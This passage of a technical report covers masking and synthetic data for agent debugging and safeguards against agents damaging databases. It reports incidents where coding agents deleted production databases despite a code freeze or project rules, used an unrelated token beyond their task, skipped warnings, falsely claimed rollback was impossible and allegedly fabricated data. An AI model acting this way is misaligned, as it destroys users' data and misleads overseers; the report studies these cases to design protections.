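The finding that stronger models lose the most also depends on measuring the loss in points. Qwen2.5-72B lost three times as many points as Teuken-7B, but its original score was more than twice as high. As a share of the original score, the losses ranged only from 8.0% to 10.6%. Teuken-7B scored zero on one benchmark with the original text, so masking couldn't lower its score there.

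Zhou and colleagues kept only the multiple-choice questions that all nine models, including the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B, had answered correctly five times. This excluded harder questions, on which a strong model might have needed more detail.

The studies also use "redaction" differently. Zhou and colleagues replaced removed names with labels such as "[NAME1]" and restored the names in answers to open-ended requests. These labels are closer to the numbered placeholders that worked best for Deußer and colleagues than to the single marker that worked worst.

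The results suggest that a stronger model can work with more of the irrelevant details hidden, but it still fails when the mask hides a fact that the answer requires. A clinic with a strong model should therefore choose what to mask for each task instead of masking everything by default.

### Tasks with many steps

Most of the models in these three studies date from 2024 or 2025 and are much less capable than those of late 2026. Newer models may make fewer avoidable mistakes, such as inventing placeholders, but no model can sort patients by values that have been replaced with random tokens. Tests that use single questions also understate the problem for agents, which work in many steps. If masking causes an error in 3% of steps and a single error makes the task fail, about 26% of ten-step tasks fail.

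Yuan and colleagues tested newer models on airline and shop customer service tasks that require an agent to call several tools. They compared Gemini 3 Flash behind pattern-based masking software with their own system, PAAC. In PAAC, Gemini plans with typed placeholders, while a small model on the user's device finds the data to hide and summarizes what the tools return. The table shows the share of tasks completed correctly.

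| Tasks | System | Nothing hidden | Names, emails, dates and similar data hidden | Further categories hidden, such as products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Pattern-based masking | 88.7% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
| Airline | PAAC | 84.7% | 64.7% | 64.0% |
| Shop | Pattern-based masking | 59.6% | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| Shop | PAAC | 89.8% | 69.3% | 58.5% |

PAAC protected far more data than pattern-based masking, but its accuracy still fell by about 21 points on the airline tasks and 31 on the shop tasks. At the strictest setting, about 16% of the private items still reached Gemini with PAAC, compared with about half with pattern-based masking. PAAC's higher scores on the shop tasks came largely from its division of labor, since it was already 30 points ahead with nothing hidden. The researchers add that a model can't use what it knows about a place whose name is hidden, so a trip-planning agent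 would need search and map tools to compensate.

Telling an agent to protect privacy can reduce its accuracy as much as dedicated privacy software does, without improving privacy. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6, *PrivacyFlow* (2026) reports an average task score of 0.846 without protection. The score fell to about 0.76 with either a privacy instruction or the paper's own software, which controls where information flows. The software raised the share of steps that met the privacy requirements from 88.2% to 96.6%, while the share with the instruction was 88.1%.

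## Can an agent fix a bug without seeing the record that caused it?

An agent can often fix a bug without the original record if it gets an invented record that causes the same failure. Making that record is hard because production failures often depend on unusual values; testing usually catches the bugs that ordinary values trigger. Masking removes unusual values because they can identify people, and many synthetic data generators leave them out.

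### What masking does to a leap day

The table shows what happens to the clinic's reminder job after different changes to Clara Weiss's birth date, 29 February 1996.

| Change | Clara's new birth date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the year | 1996 | The job fails on every patient, because a year isn't a date |
| Round to the start of a month | 1996-03-01 | The job gets past Clara's row |
| Add noise | 1996-03-09 | The job gets past Clara's row |
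| Swap birth dates between patients | 1994-07-11 | The job crashes at the row that received 29 February |
| Change only the year, to another leap year | 2004-02-29 | The job crashes as before |

Keeping only the year is the most misleading change. An agent might make the job accept bare years, which would fix a problem that the real data doesn't have. Swapping preserves this bug because the crash depends on a single column. It would usually hide a bug that depends on a combination of values, such as a birth date with a certain diagnosis.

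A small sample of real rows would probably miss the bug too. One day in 1,461 is a leap day, so a random sample of 500 patients contains nobody born on 29 February with probability (1460/1461)^500, or about 71%. A synthetic table of 500 patients is just as likely to miss it, but if the clinic generates the table from rules alone, it can add rows without exposing anyone. With 4,400 birth dates spread over the whole calendar, the chance of at least one 29 February is about 95%. This works only because leap days are valid dates. A generator that follows the rules would never produce a birth date with a stray letter, even if that typo had caused the crash.

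A capable coding agent might find the clinic's bug by reading the code, since replacing the year in a date is a well-known cause of leap-day errors. But agents are much less reliable when nothing points them to a failure. In *PROBE* (2026), agents searched whole code repositories for bugs without bug reports. Across ten models, the best setup found only 20.8% of the bugs that the maintainers fixed. The clinic's agent would have an error log, which narrows the search.

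### How often masked values reproduce a failure

Masserini, Ginelli and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct measurement in *Anonymizing Test Data in Android*. They studied 19 bugs that depended on user input, in 17 open-source phone apps. They masked the value behind each failure and checked whether the masked value still caused it. They repeated this 100 times for every setting, for more than 11,000 runs in total. Each range below spans the averages for one method's different settings.

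| Method | What replaces the original value | Runs that reproduced the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed text | Random text | 11% to 18% |
| Suppressed text with special characters kept | Random text that contains the original's special characters | 49% |
| Suppressed number | A random number from the allowed range | 41% |
| Recoding | A random number from the same interval | 49% to 58% |
| Noise | A random number near the original | 52% to 54% |
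| Rounding | The middle of the interval | 38% to 63% |

Keeping special characters helped because many of the text bugs came from an apostrophe, a slash or a comma. This method might turn "example!" into "HQb!Ha", which reveals almost nothing about the original. Keeping the length of the text didn't help. A mask is therefore useful for debugging if it preserves the feature that triggers the bug, but people often don't know which feature that is until they have diagnosed the bug.

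Results also varied widely between bugs. Two of the eight number bugs appeared with any number, because the apps mishandled the decimal separator. Without those two, suppressed numbers would have reproduced the failure in 21% of runs instead of 41%.

Birday, a birthday app, had a bug almost identical to the clinic's. It crashed when a user added a birthday on 29 February, and the researchers tested it with Clara's birth date, 29 February 1996. Suppression and rounding never reproduced the crash. Recoding reproduced it in at most 2% of runs, and noise in 5% to 8%. With noise, a tester would need 36 to 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the crash.

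With suppression, the test drew the day, month and year at random, which gives a valid 29 February about once in 1,488 attempts. A 95% chance of drawing one at least once would take almost 4,500 attempts, which is impractical by hand but feasible for an agent that can run tests automatically. The agent would also have to recognize the right failure, because in three apps the random values exposed bugs that nobody had been looking for, and it could fix one of those instead.

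Reproducing the Birday crash also reveals the user's day and month of birth, because no other date causes it. This limits how well any method can protect Clara.

The study provides little evidence about bugs in general, because the researchers chose only failures that depended on input. They also replayed recorded actions in apps, without using an agent or a company database.

### Code that masked data never reaches

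Companies that test business software on masked databases have a related problem. In *Is Data Privacy Always Good for Software Testing?*, Grechanik, Csallner and colleagues (2010) found that k-anonymity "seriously degrades" test coverage, which is the share of a program's statements that run during testing.

Taneja, Grechanik and colleagues (2011) explain why in *Testing software in age of data privacy*, using the example of a program that has separate code for patients over 60 from Palau. If masking changes every nationality to "Human", that code never runs, so testers can't find bugs in it. In the earlier study, Datafly, a program that makes tables k-anonymous, reduced coverage by as much as 80% of its original level, with the largest loss at k = 7.

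Taneja and colleagues propose an alternative that replaces values with other real values from the same column. The data holder chooses how likely each value is to change. The table shows coverage for their four test programs at the strictest setting.

| Program | Original data | Replaced values |
|---|---|---|
| Supermarket logistics | 53% | 49% |
| Customer support | 77% | 57% |
| Unix usage statistics | 61% | 56% |
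| Insurance quotes | 62% | 53% |

The customer support program lost the most because its decisions depend on several columns at once, and replacing each value independently breaks up the combinations. The logistics program mostly uses its data in calculations, so it still runs the same code with other values.

However, coverage would be a poor way to tell whether a test can catch the clinic's bug. The line that calculates the check-up date runs for every patient, so a test with no leap-day birthdays could reach 100% coverage and still miss the crash.

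Another approach shrinks the database as well as masking it. Li, Grechanik and Poshyvanyk (2014), in *Sanitizing And Minimizing Databases For Software Application Test Outsourcing*, group similar patients and replace each group with one representative record. In tests on two programs, this made the database more than ten times smaller and reduced coverage by no more than 25%. Averaging the records in a group can create impossible patients, such as a man who has had a hysterectomy, so the software also derives rules from the real table to make such records less likely. But records of typical patients are of little use for fixing the clinic's bug, which only an unusual record triggers.

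### Solving for a different record

Software can instead work out what a failure requires and invent everything else. In 2008 Castro, Costa and Martin, in *Better Bug Reporting With Better Privacy*, showed how to do this for crash reports. Their method uses path conditions, which are the conditions an input must meet for the program to take the same route through its code to the failure:

1. When a program crashes, software on the user's computer replays the run and records each instruction.
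2. It treats the input as unknown, like x in an equation, and writes down a condition at every branch that depends on it. This technique is symbolic execution.
3. A solver finds a different input that meets all the conditions.
4. The software company receives only the new input, which causes the same crash.

In one example, a web server crashed because of a long web address that contained a customer's name, a product and a credit card number. The standard Windows error report included all of this. The new input was the command "GET" followed by a space and 21 empty characters.

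For Clara's row, the path conditions are that the month is 2 and the day is 29. The solver could return 29 February 2004 with an invented name, postcode, diagnosis and phone number. The clinic should apply the method to her row alone. Before reaching her row, the full run checked whether Ana Ruiz and Ben Okafor were due for a reminder, so its path conditions would also reveal something about their birthdays.

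Castro and colleagues measure disclosure in bits. If a share α of all possible inputs meets the conditions, the new input reveals −log₂(α) bits about the original. Each bit halves the number of possibilities. In the web server example, the first four characters are fixed, which reveals 4 × 8 = 32 bits. Each of the other 21 characters can have any of 256 values except two, which adds 21 × −log₂(254/256), or about 0.2 bits.

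The same measure works for Clara's birth date. A century has about 36,525 days, so a full birth date contains log₂(36,525), or 15.2 bits. 25 of those days are 29 February, so revealing only that she was born on a 29 February reveals −log₂(25/36,525), or 10.5 bits. The remaining 4.6 bits are the year. No method can reveal less and still reproduce the crash, because only a 29 February causes it.

The number of bits doesn't show how easily someone can identify Clara. She is the only one of the clinic's six patients born on 29 February, but among 10,000 patients, about seven would share that birthday. The measure also treats all inputs as equally likely, but some birth dates and names are more common than others.

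The researchers tested five real bugs in five programs. For a confidential Word document of 2.48 megabytes, the new file revealed at most 0.19% of the bits. That could still be almost five kilobytes of information, but Word's own recovery tool extracted only "WordDocument", "1Table" and "@" from the new file, compared with 28,295 words from the original. Reports for the other programs revealed up to 12.2% of the bits, but the researchers found no user data among them. Each report took less than 100 seconds to make. The method is less reliable for bugs that depend on timing, because the same input doesn't always cause the same failure.

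### Groups of patients and alternative paths

Path conditions can also help mask a whole database. kb-anonymity, a 2011 method that Masserini and colleagues summarize, combines them with k-anonymity. It replaces records with artificial ones that take the same path through the program. Suppose each artificial record must represent at least k patients on that path. If the clinic had 10,000 patients, seven of them born on 29 February, it could release a leap-day record for any k up to seven. With six patients, Clara is the only one on the crashing path, so the clinic would have to leave out the record that explains the bug. The method works only with numeric data and code that symbolic execution can analyze.

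kb-anonymity has a further weakness when the program changes. Lucia, Lo and colleagues (2012), in *kbe-Anonymity*, point out that the data holder may release new data for each version, and that someone who compares the releases could infer private information, as with the clinic's health report and staffing plan. The researchers' own method addresses this risk, and in tests on three Java programs it preserved enough of the paths for testing. An agent changes the program with every attempted fix, so the clinic should let it reuse one artificial record instead of making a new one from the real data each time.

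An execution path can also reveal facts about a user that have nothing to do with the bug. Matos, Garcia and Romano's *REAP* describes a program that adjusts a score for age, sex and marital status, then divides by zero for every user. Anyone's data would cause the crash, but an input that follows one user's exact path has to match that user's sex and marital status. Their software looks for another path to the same failure by taking short detours from the original.

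In tests on six applications, inputs based on the original path revealed about 45% of the bits on average. The better of two search methods reduced this to 16.8% and took at most a few minutes. An older tool designed to explore every path ran out of memory or found no alternative within 24 hours, except on the smallest application. Alternative paths wouldn't help with the clinic's bug, since every path to the crash requires the date 29 February.

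### Making a failing record inside the clinic

The clinic doesn't need symbolic execution for such a simple bug. Software on its own server can make a safe record by trial and error:

1. It runs the job on each row separately, with text messages switched off, and finds the row that crashes.
2. It replaces the name, postcode, diagnosis and phone number with invented values, one at a time. The job still crashes, so all four can stay invented.
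3. It tries other birth dates. The job crashes for 29 February in other leap years, but not for any other day.
4. It checks that the finished record causes the same error at the same line of code.

The agent then receives only "Test Patient, 2004-02-29, 40000, asthma, 555-0100". The software must propose valid values, because a database would reject 29 February 2003 before the job could run. Matos and colleagues note that methods which delete random parts of an input often fail because they produce invalid values, such as credit card numbers that don't pass a checksum. An outside agent could write the trial-and-error software from a table description, but it shouldn't see the intermediate results, because they contain real values.

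This procedure removes unnecessary data and alters what remains. *On Privacy and Utility while Improving Software Quality*, a survey of such methods, found that doing both gave strong privacy while keeping the data useful.

With a failing record, the agent can write a reproduction test, which fails before the fix and passes after it. *ReProAgent* (2026) reports that such tests consistently improved two existing repair systems. Agents often can't write one from a bug report alone. In *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025), the agents' own tests triggered the bug only about 40% of the time. Newer agents may do better, but with a record known to crash the job, they can skip most of the guessing about what triggers the bug.

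### Logs and traces that keep the comparison

Some bugs depend on how two values compare. Suppose a clinic's program sends Ben Okafor's appointments to Ana Ruiz. An agent looking for the cause needs to know that the request and the returned rows belong to different patients, but not who they are.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, tested this with traces, which record each step of a run. They built three data-processing workflows with synthetic customers and introduced 210 faults, such as selecting the wrong customer or changing an amount. A diagnostic program read each trace and proposed a change to the settings. The researchers then reran the workflow and checked its output. They also searched the traces of all 240 runs, including 30 without faults, for the identity of the customer in the request.

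| What the trace contained | Correct output, out of 210 faults | Customer exposed, out of 240 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 210 | 240 |
| Text after search patterns removed identifiers | 140 | 163 |
| Records without the sensitive fields | 140 | 226 |
| Text after masking by Presidio | 184 | 235 |
| Only counts, settings and similar metadata | 115 | 0 |
| Metadata and results of comparisons | 210 | 0 |
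| Consistent pseudonyms within each run | 210 | 0 |

Ordinary redaction did badly on both measures. Its search patterns replaced both customers' identifiers with placeholders, so the diagnostic program couldn't determine whether the identifiers belonged to the same person. The patterns also often missed an encoded copy of the email address in a notification. The trace with comparison results showed that none of the rows belonged to the requested customer, which was enough to correct the setting.

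The zeros in the last column cover only searches for identifiers. An attacker who already knew how many rows each customer had could identify the customer in 97 of the 240 runs, whichever trace they received. Removing certain counts from the trace that included comparison results stopped this attack without preventing any repairs.

These findings may overstate how well comparison results work, because the researchers chose the comparisons with the same kinds of fault in mind. A separately written program fixed all 42 faults when given pseudonyms but 39 when given comparison results. In two of the three failures, the trace lacked a setting that the program needed. Both programs followed fixed rules, whereas an agent could ask for the missing setting.

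For the clinic's crash, a useful entry would be "this patient's birthday does not exist in the current year." To get that entry, the clinic's programmers would have to think of checking for such birthdays before the crash, or add the check afterward and run the job again. Replacing the whole birth date with a pseudonym would hide the cause.

Many developers say anonymization makes logs less useful. In a survey in *Protecting Privacy in Software Logs* (2024), 38.1% of respondents said the effect was significant, and another 33.3% said it was moderate. The survey did not measure how many bugs went unfixed as a result.

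### When no single record is at fault

Some failures depend on the state of the whole system. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) follows a coding agent through eight database incidents in a company's messaging system. In five, several processes interfered with each other, for example by waiting for the same database row. In all five, the agent couldn't access information it needed, and its first diagnosis or fix was wrong. In four of the five, it also made a reasoning error.

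The agent could write queries, but a person had to run them on the production database. By the time the result came back, the lock blocking the system could already have disappeared. In one incident, the agent tried releasing a lock earlier, but failures kept appearing in the logs, and only the third change worked.

The agent mostly lacked information about the database itself, such as which processes held locks, rather than about customers. The clinic could provide this information without opening the patient table, although it would have to mask any values that appear in the text of logged queries. Pinto proposes a restricted interface for requesting such information, a tool that records short-lived locks, and a way to replay production activity. A replay would contain patient data unless the clinic replaced that data first.

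In another incident, the program crashed because it loaded an entire audience into memory at once. A synthetic table with enough rows could reproduce such a crash, even if none of the rows resembled a real customer.

The evidence comes from one company, and Pinto directed the agent there. An open-weight DeepSeek model handled about 79% of the model calls, so a stronger model might have made fewer mistakes. The study had no comparison group with full access, so it can't show how many failed fixes that access would have prevented.

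### Giving the agent one real record

Sometimes the invented record doesn't reproduce the crash, perhaps because the real one contains an invisible character. The developer could then approve access to one column of one row for a limited time. The software that made the invented record can identify the row and column, so the agent doesn't have to search the table.

Companies faced the same problem with outside testers before they used agents. Taneja and colleagues found that some companies let testers work with real data only in a secured room, without network connections, phone calls or cameras. An isolated server is the equivalent for an agent, but only if the model also runs on that server.

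The agent also shouldn't copy Clara's real birth date into its test. Code repositories keep old versions, and every developer who downloads the code would get the date. A test with 29 February 2004 works just as well.

### Checking the fix on the real table

After the agent writes a fix, the clinic can run the new code on a copy of the real table, with text messages switched off, and tell the agent only whether it worked. This often catches problems that the invented record doesn't cover, without showing the agent any rows.

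The clinic should also check that every patient gets a check-up date, because the agent could stop the crash by making the job skip every patient whose birthday doesn't exist this year. The job would finish and the reproduction test would pass, but Clara would get no reminder in non-leap years. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an experiment in which some fixes passed the reproduction test but failed other tests that the repair system hadn't seen. The clinic should also decide whether Clara's check-up date in non-leap years is 28 February or 1 March.

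Even a pass-or-fail answer can reveal a diagnosis if, for example, the query fails only when Clara has depression. The clinic should therefore limit the number of checks and have a person review the code before each one.

### The comparison that is still missing

No published study appears to compare how often coding agents fix the same bugs when given raw data and when given reduced data. Masserini and colleagues measured bug reproduction without an agent, Xu and colleagues measured bug repair by rule-based programs, and Pinto observed an agent but did not vary the data it received.

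A direct test would use a collection of database applications filled with synthetic customers who stand in for real ones. Researchers would add bugs that depend on a rare value, a combination of columns, a link between tables or the amount of data. Each bug needs a known fix and hidden tests. The same agent would then attempt every bug with the same code and error message, but with different data:

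- no data at all
- a table description
- a masked copy
- a synthetic table
- an invented record that causes the failure
- one approved real record
- the full raw table

The version without data matters because an agent may fix many bugs from the code alone. If it fixed 60% of bugs with no data and 62% with the raw table, hiding the data would lower the fix rate only slightly, whatever the method.

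For each version, the researchers should record whether the agent reproduced the failure, whether its fix passed the hidden tests, how many attempts it needed, and which personal data entered its context. *Agentic Bug Reproduction for Effective Automated Program Repair at Google* (2025) has a useful standard for reproduction. It counts a test as plausible only if the test fails on the faulty program and passes once developers apply the known fix.

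The test would need about 385 bugs for each version of the data to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the fix rate from 60% to 50% at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes that each version is tested on different bugs. Testing every version on the same bugs would usually require fewer, because some bugs are hard for an agent whatever data it has.

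## Does a reduced view stop an agent from damaging data?

A reduced view limits what an agent can read, but damage depends on where the agent can write. Suppose the clinic masks every column of its patient table but gives the agent an account with full write access. The agent can still run this:

```sql
DELETE FROM patients;
```

A command can delete every patient record without showing the agent a single name. In security, confidentiality means protection against unwanted reading, and integrity means protection against unwanted changes. Masking, noise and synthetic data protect confidentiality. To protect integrity, an organization has to control which systems the agent's credentials can reach and check the work it returns.

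### Three deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building a web app with an agent from the coding platform Replit. The agent was to build a front end for a database of business contacts, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The app and its database both ran on Replit, so the agent worked in the same environment as the live data. Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that Lemkin ordered a code freeze after nine days, but the agent deleted the live database anyway.

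The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. But according to The Stack, Replit had documented that a rollback also reverses database changes, and Lemkin recovered his data that way. With a separate development database, the same command would have destroyed only test contacts. Replit introduced separate development databases afterward, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*.

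PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its production database in April 2026 even though its agent was working in a separate test environment. The founder describes what happened in Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*:

1. A Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had a routine task in the test environment.
2. It ran into a credential that didn't match, and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume.
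3. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created this token to manage web domains at the hosting company Railway.
4. The token also allowed the agent to delete volumes. A single request removed the production database and the backups stored with it, in nine seconds.

The newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway later recovered the database, and that both companies confirmed the recovery. Abdelwahab writes in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups offsite.

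Accounts differ on which credential the agent used. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that it found an AWS key, but Crane and Railway both describe a Railway token. Accounts also differ on whether PocketOS could have chosen a safer token. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, and says the agent's token covered the whole account. He concedes Railway didn't make the right choice obvious.

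PocketOS already had a separate environment, but the token also gave access to resources outside it. If the company had kept its tests in a separate account, with no production token on the agent's machine, the mistake would have deleted only a test volume.

In July 2026 a developer lost a production database because an agent gave a tool the wrong address. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that the developer let Claude Opus 5 run commands directly on the Supabase database for a personal website. The agent used a command from Prisma, a tool that manages database structures. The command needs a scratch database, called a shadow database, which Prisma empties at the start of every run. The agent entered the production database's address instead.

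Prisma dropped all 22 tables, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). The site lost its users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Prisma then began to rebuild the tables from outdated files that lacked two of them. The developer recovered or recreated most of the content from backups and other sources. If the agent had known only the address of a test copy, it would have emptied that copy instead.

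Masking would not have prevented any of these losses, because none of the deletions depended on reading customer data. We can't estimate from these cases how often agents damage databases, since people mostly report spectacular failures.

### Why warnings aren't enough

Lemkin had ordered a freeze, and Crane's project rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands. Neither instruction removed the agent's ability to delete the data.

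Software warnings have a similar weakness. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that when a warning stops an automated command, the error message often includes the option that skips the warning. An agent trying to finish its task may add that option. In one case he describes, a request to change a single field ended with 87 dropped tables because a settings file pointed to production.

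Madden works for Prisma. The company's *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More* describes a version of its tool that recognizes popular coding agents and requires explicit confirmation before resetting a database. The confirmation protects against one dangerous command, but the PocketOS agent sent its request straight to the hosting company, where no such check existed.

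### Credentials that can't reach production

The clinic can prevent most accidents of this kind by making sure that the agent has no credential for the live system:

1. It removes production passwords and tokens from every file the agent can read. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes an agent that never looked for production credentials but picked up the database address from a settings file in its working folder. Without that file, the same command would have run on a local database.
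2. It creates a separate account for the agent that works only in the test environment, with tokens that expire after a short time.
3. It blocks network connections from the agent's machine to the production database and to the hosting company's controls.
4. It tries to connect to production from the agent's machine, using every credential stored there. Every attempt should fail.

Limiting a token to one environment isn't always enough. A token for managing the clinic's production web address has to work in production, so it should also be limited to that one operation. Otherwise someone who finds it may be able to delete the patient table.

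The clinic also needs a way to undo a deletion if one of these barriers fails. It should keep backups under an account that the agent can't use and practice restoring them. Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours, including those requested by software, so customers have time to cancel.

### Read-only replicas

Sometimes an agent needs current data, for example to find out why last night's job failed. The clinic can then give it a read-only replica, a second database that continuously copies every change from the live one. The replica returns an error if the agent tries to change or delete a row.

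A replica can't serve as a backup, because if someone deletes Clara Weiss's row from the live table, the row soon disappears from the replica too. The replica also contains all the real patient data unless the clinic gives the agent only a restricted view. It limits only what the agent can do through the database, so an agent with a Railway token could still delete the volume that stores the live database.

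For some tasks, the agent doesn't need the tables. *Operate with confidence* (Eubank, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) describes a Supabase tool that lets coding agents run read-only queries on production logs, on a schedule if the user wants. The clinic's agent could use such a tool to detect the crash, though the log entry might contain Clara's name.

### Database branches

An agent can't test a change on a read-only replica. For this it needs a database branch, an isolated copy that shares unchanged data with the original. Most branches use copy-on-write, which works as follows:

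1. The clinic creates a branch. The database copies no patient rows, and the branch simply points to the same stored data as the original.
2. The agent changes Clara's postcode on the branch.
3. The database copies the small block of storage that contains her row, and changes only the copy.
4. The original still points to the old block, so the live table shows the old postcode.
5. The agent finishes its tests, and the clinic deletes the branch.

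Agents use this feature heavily. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) reports that at the database company Neon, agents created 20 times more branches than people and performed 50 times more rollbacks. The paper doesn't explain how these figures were measured, so they are only a rough indication.

*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six database systems and techniques handle such use. It simulated five kinds of agent work, from software development to planning with up to 1,000 branches. No system completed all five within two hours. Neon's cloud service allowed only 20 active branches at once, so it finished only 25 of 100 steps in the software development test.

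Neon and Dolt, the two most capable systems, were slow at different operations. Neon took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch to one, partly because of network delays and because it starts a separate computing process for each branch. Dolt created and switched branches almost instantly, but its reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated.

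These limits matter little to a clinic with one agent and one bug. In the benchmark's debugging test, an agent searches a list of past changes for the one that caused an error. It creates a branch from an earlier, error-free state, replays half of the changes and checks for the error. It then keeps halving the part that must contain the cause. Searching 1,000 changes this way takes about ten branches. Five of the six systems completed this test, and the sixth failed because its provider had switched off the researchers' access.

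### What a branch leaves out

Suppose the agent runs the repaired reminder job on a branch of the clinic's database. The branch protects the patient table, but the job still sends text messages through an outside company, so real patients get reminders from a test. The clinic should connect the branch to a fake messaging service that records texts without sending them.

Ang, Huang and colleagues argue in *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) that branching a database is necessary but not sufficient, because agents also change files, running programs and outside services. If an agent moves to a new database branch while its program keeps running, the program may still use table details it stored from the old branch. Their tool therefore also saves the state of programs and files. In preliminary tests, it saved 1 GB of memory and files in 1.46 seconds, compared with 8.84 seconds for an existing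 method. Outside services remain difficult because they would have to offer versions of their own, or developers would have to simulate them.

*Chronos* (Zhou, Mohoney and colleagues, 2026) presents software that creates one branch across several databases and a file system. The software labels every version of a record with a range of numbers, and each branch contains the versions whose range includes its position. Suppose the label on Clara's row covers 1 to 99, the live data is at position 50, and the agent's new branch is at position 2, so both contain the same row. When the agent changes her postcode, Chronos stores the new version for positions 2 to 49 and keeps the old version for the rest, so the live data doesn't change.

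Chronos also coordinates merges, which carry changes from one branch into another. If the agent has changed both a patient's record and a letter stored as a file, Chronos prepares both changes before making them visible together. It completed all five BranchBench workflows, and in separate tests ordinary queries took 1.12 to 1.75 times as long as without branching. However, the isolation holds only if every query goes through Chronos, so an agent with a password for the underlying database could bypass it.

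### Reviewed migrations

A migration is a file of commands that changes a database's structure or the data in it. The agent can write one and test it on a branch, but a person should approve it before a separate account runs it on the live database. The version of Prisma that Madden describes adds several checks:

1. It compares the current table structure with the desired one and calculates the necessary changes without connecting to any database.
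2. It labels each operation, for example as "additive" or "destructive", so that a reviewer can see which ones delete something.
3. It refuses to run if the database isn't at the exact version from which the migration starts.
4. It tests a condition before and after each operation. When it adds a phone column, it first confirms that the column is missing and then that it exists. If the second test fails, it cancels the migration and leaves the database unchanged.

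This is a vendor's description of its own product, and it includes no measurements. The version check would stop many mix-ups, but it can't distinguish a test database from a production database with the same structure. Madden also acknowledges that no tool can stop an agent from opening its own connection if it has the production password. Reviewed migrations therefore work only when combined with separate credentials.

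The text of a migration may not show how much data it will change. The reviewer should also see the result of a trial run on a branch, including how many rows it changed or deleted.

### A branch of production contains the same patients

A branch protects the live table from the agent, but it does nothing to protect the patients' privacy. The agent can read Clara's diagnosis on a branch just as easily as in the original, and can leak it in the same ways. The clinic needs both protections:

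| What the agent gets | Real patient data it could leak | Damage it could do to live records |
|---|---|---|
| Masked view, with an account that can write to the live table | Little, if the masking is good | Severe |
| Read-only replica | All of it | None through this account |
| Branch of production | All of it | None through this account |
| Branch of a masked copy | Little, if the masking is good | None through this account |

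The clinic should mask the data where the agent has no access, load the masked rows into a new database, and let the agent create branches from that database. If the clinic instead creates a branch of production and then masks the rows on it, the original values may remain in the branch's history. Dolt, for example, keeps the full history of its data even after a user deletes a branch. The clinic can add an invented patient born on 29 February to the new database so that the reminder job still crashes.

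### When a fix works only on invented rows

The agent's work eventually has to return to the live system, but the clinic should transfer only code and reviewed commands, never the rows. Dolt, for example, can merge branches, but merging masked rows into production would replace real phone numbers with false ones.

A command that looks correct can still fail on real data. Suppose the agent suggests storing postcodes as numbers to speed up searches. All the synthetic postcodes start with 40, so its tests pass. But a real patient who moved to another city has the postcode 01067, which becomes 1067. The database reports no error, and the patient's letters get lost.

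The clinic can catch this error by testing the command on a copy of the real table that the agent can't read, then converting the new values back to text and counting how many differ from the originals. It should also compare the number of rows and blank fields before and after the test. If the agent has to state in advance how many rows its command will change, software can cancel the live run if the actual number differs.

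Real data also changes between the test and the live run. For a risky change, the clinic can start with a small group of patients and check the result before continuing.

### When masked values replace real ones

An agent that corrects Clara's postcode in a masked row can overwrite her real phone number, because many programs save the whole record. The clinic can prevent this by giving the agent's account permission to update only the column that it needs to change:

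```sql
GRANT UPDATE (postcode) ON patients TO agent;
```

If the account has no other write permissions, the database rejects any command that would also set the phone number, so the program must send only the new postcode instead of the whole record.

A rule that phone numbers may contain only digits and hyphens would also catch a mask such as "xxx-xxxx", but not a realistic substitute such as 555-0864. To catch realistic substitutes, the clinic could keep a protected list of each patient's substitute values and reject any update that contains one. After each change, it should also check that the columns the agent had no reason to touch still match their previous values.

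A masked value can do harm even if the agent doesn't copy it. Suppose the clinic adds noise to birth dates and asks the agent to fill in a new column showing who is old enough for a screening program. Patients near the age limit may be marked incorrectly, even though the agent has permission to write to the column and every entry has the right format. The agent should instead write the formula, and the clinic's software should apply it to the real birth dates.

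### When invented records enter production

An agent may also add records of people who don't exist. Lemkin accused Replit's agent of fabricating reports and user data, according to SFist (2025). Invented patients would distort the clinic's statistics.

The clinic can give all synthetic patients an ID that starts with T and set a rule in the live database that rejects such IDs. This prevents anyone from loading synthetic records by mistake, but an agent could still make up a patient and give it an ordinary ID.

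*Agentic Data Environments* proposes a stricter rule that every new row must come from a real source record. In its example, an agent prepares a tax return and copies business expenses from a table of receipts. If the agent invents a Porsche purchase, the database should reject the row because no receipt supports it. The clinic could similarly require a registration form for each new patient and an existing patient for each appointment.

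The researchers enforce rules about where data may come from by rewriting each query before it runs. On a standard benchmark with five database systems, the rewriting added almost no time. Asking a language model to check the queries worked much worse. On 13 queries and a very simple rule, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached only 0.4 out of 1 on F1 (a score that combines precision and recall).

Such a rule checks a record's source but not its accuracy. If the agent can write to the table of registration forms, it can invent a form and then a patient to match, so the clinic has to prevent the agent from writing to that table.

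## What do data protection laws require?

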